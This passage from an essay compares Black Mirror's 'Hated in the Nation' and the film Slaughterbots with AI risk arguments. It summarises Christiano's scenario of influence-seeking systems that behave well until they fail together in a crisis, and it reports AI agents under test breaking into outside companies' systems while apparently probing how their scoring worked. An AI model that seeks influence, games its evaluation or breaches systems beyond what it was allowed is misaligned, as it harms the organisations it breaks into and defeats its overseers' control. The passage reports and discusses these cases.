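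The second part is more violent. Christiano suggested that training might by chance produce systems that seek influence, because influence helps them do well at almost any task. They would behave well as long as good behaviour kept them in use. Then, during some crisis, many might fail together, and people who had come to depend on them could not recover control.

The ADIs resemble this mostly on the surface. A country relies on them, they shut down when Li orders it, and then they all attack at once. But Scholes gave the drones their purpose, while Christiano's systems would have acquired theirs in training, without anyone wanting it. Scholes's method fits the first part better. He wants to punish cruelty, which is hard to measure, so he counts hashtags, and the count includes a police officer who only wanted to provoke him.

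Several break-ins reported in 2026 had no human attacker like Scholes directing them. In July, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring worked. The only people a detective could have found behind these break-ins were those who set up the tests.

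### *Slaughterbots*

A year after "Hated in the Nation", another film about small killer drones appeared, this one with a political purpose. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the line about fetching coffee, made *Slaughterbots*, which lasts about eight minutes, with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. In the film, an executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Somebody then uses the drones to murder politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell warns viewers about machines that choose whom to kill.

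The film never identifies the attackers, so it is a useful example of how a story about a swarm can frighten people without a villain who has a name and a grievance. Keeping the attackers unknown also helped Russell's aim of getting viewers to support a ban on the weapons, because if they could blame one man, they might want him arrested instead.

*Slaughterbots* can do this more easily than "Hated in the Nation" because it runs eight minutes rather than 89, makes one point, and has no investigation to sustain. Its technology is also simpler to argue about. Its drones are weapons from the start, so a treaty against autonomous weapons at least addresses them. The ADIs are farm equipment with cameras, so a government could sign such a treaty in good faith and still order a fleet of them.

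Its campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva in November 2017, and it had over two million views on YouTube. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied that every weapon has a countermeasure and that chicken wire would stop these drones. He also doubted that a treaty would restrain terrorists. Russell and three co-authors answered that the danger lay in numbers, since a small group could launch as many drones as it could buy. The Awl's *The "Black Mirror" Episode About Bees Was Dumb* had raised Scharre's first objection against the ADIs a year earlier, by asking why nobody put on a motorcycle helmet. A helmet might have protected Clara Meades for an afternoon, but it would do little for 387,036 people who do not know that they are targets.

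The attention did not quickly produce a ban. The Future of Life Institute released a sequel in 2021 that called for one again.

### What the episodes do to their viewers

Den of Geek's reviewer hoped that "Smithereens" might save a life by persuading somebody not to look at a phone while driving. Nobody seems to have tested this. There is little research on whether *Black Mirror* changes what viewers believe about technology, and no well-known experiment on either episode.

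The nearest evidence concerns other films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found that people who had watched more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have caused this opposition, or people who already distrusted the machines may have enjoyed the films more. Any simple survey of *Black Mirror* fans would have the same problem. VODzilla.co suggests that how impressed a viewer is may depend on how much they already think about technology in their daily life, in which case the series would have most success with people who already think about the subject and least need prompting to do so.

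A better study would randomly assign half its participants to watch "Smithereens" and half to watch an unrelated drama, then check some weeks later how many in each group had silenced their notifications in the car. For "Hated in the Nation", researchers could show one group the episode and give another a plain summary of the same events, then ask both how much they blame Granular, the government, the hashtag users and Scholes. If the viewers blamed individuals more and institutions less than the readers did, that would give some support to the critics who think Scholes spoils the premise.

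Teachers already use the series without such results. *Hated in the Nation and #DeathTo* belongs to a collection that teaches philosophy through the episodes, and Melbourne Law School's essay uses the ADIs to introduce readers to the misuse of surveillance. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, has students pretend to be *Black Mirror*'s writers. They take an existing technology, imagine how it might go wrong in a few years, and discuss how to prevent it. Shamika Klassen and Fiesler (2022) reported that students found the exercise engaging, which is encouraging but is little evidence of what those students will build later.

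Neither episode has become a standard example in writing on AI safety, where *Slaughterbots* is better known. Part of the reason may be a complaint from technologists, mentioned in Noahpinion, that the series is too pessimistic about technology. Noahpinion argues that the pessimism is really about human nature, since most people use most technologies for harmless things. Brooker has said that his stories are not warnings.
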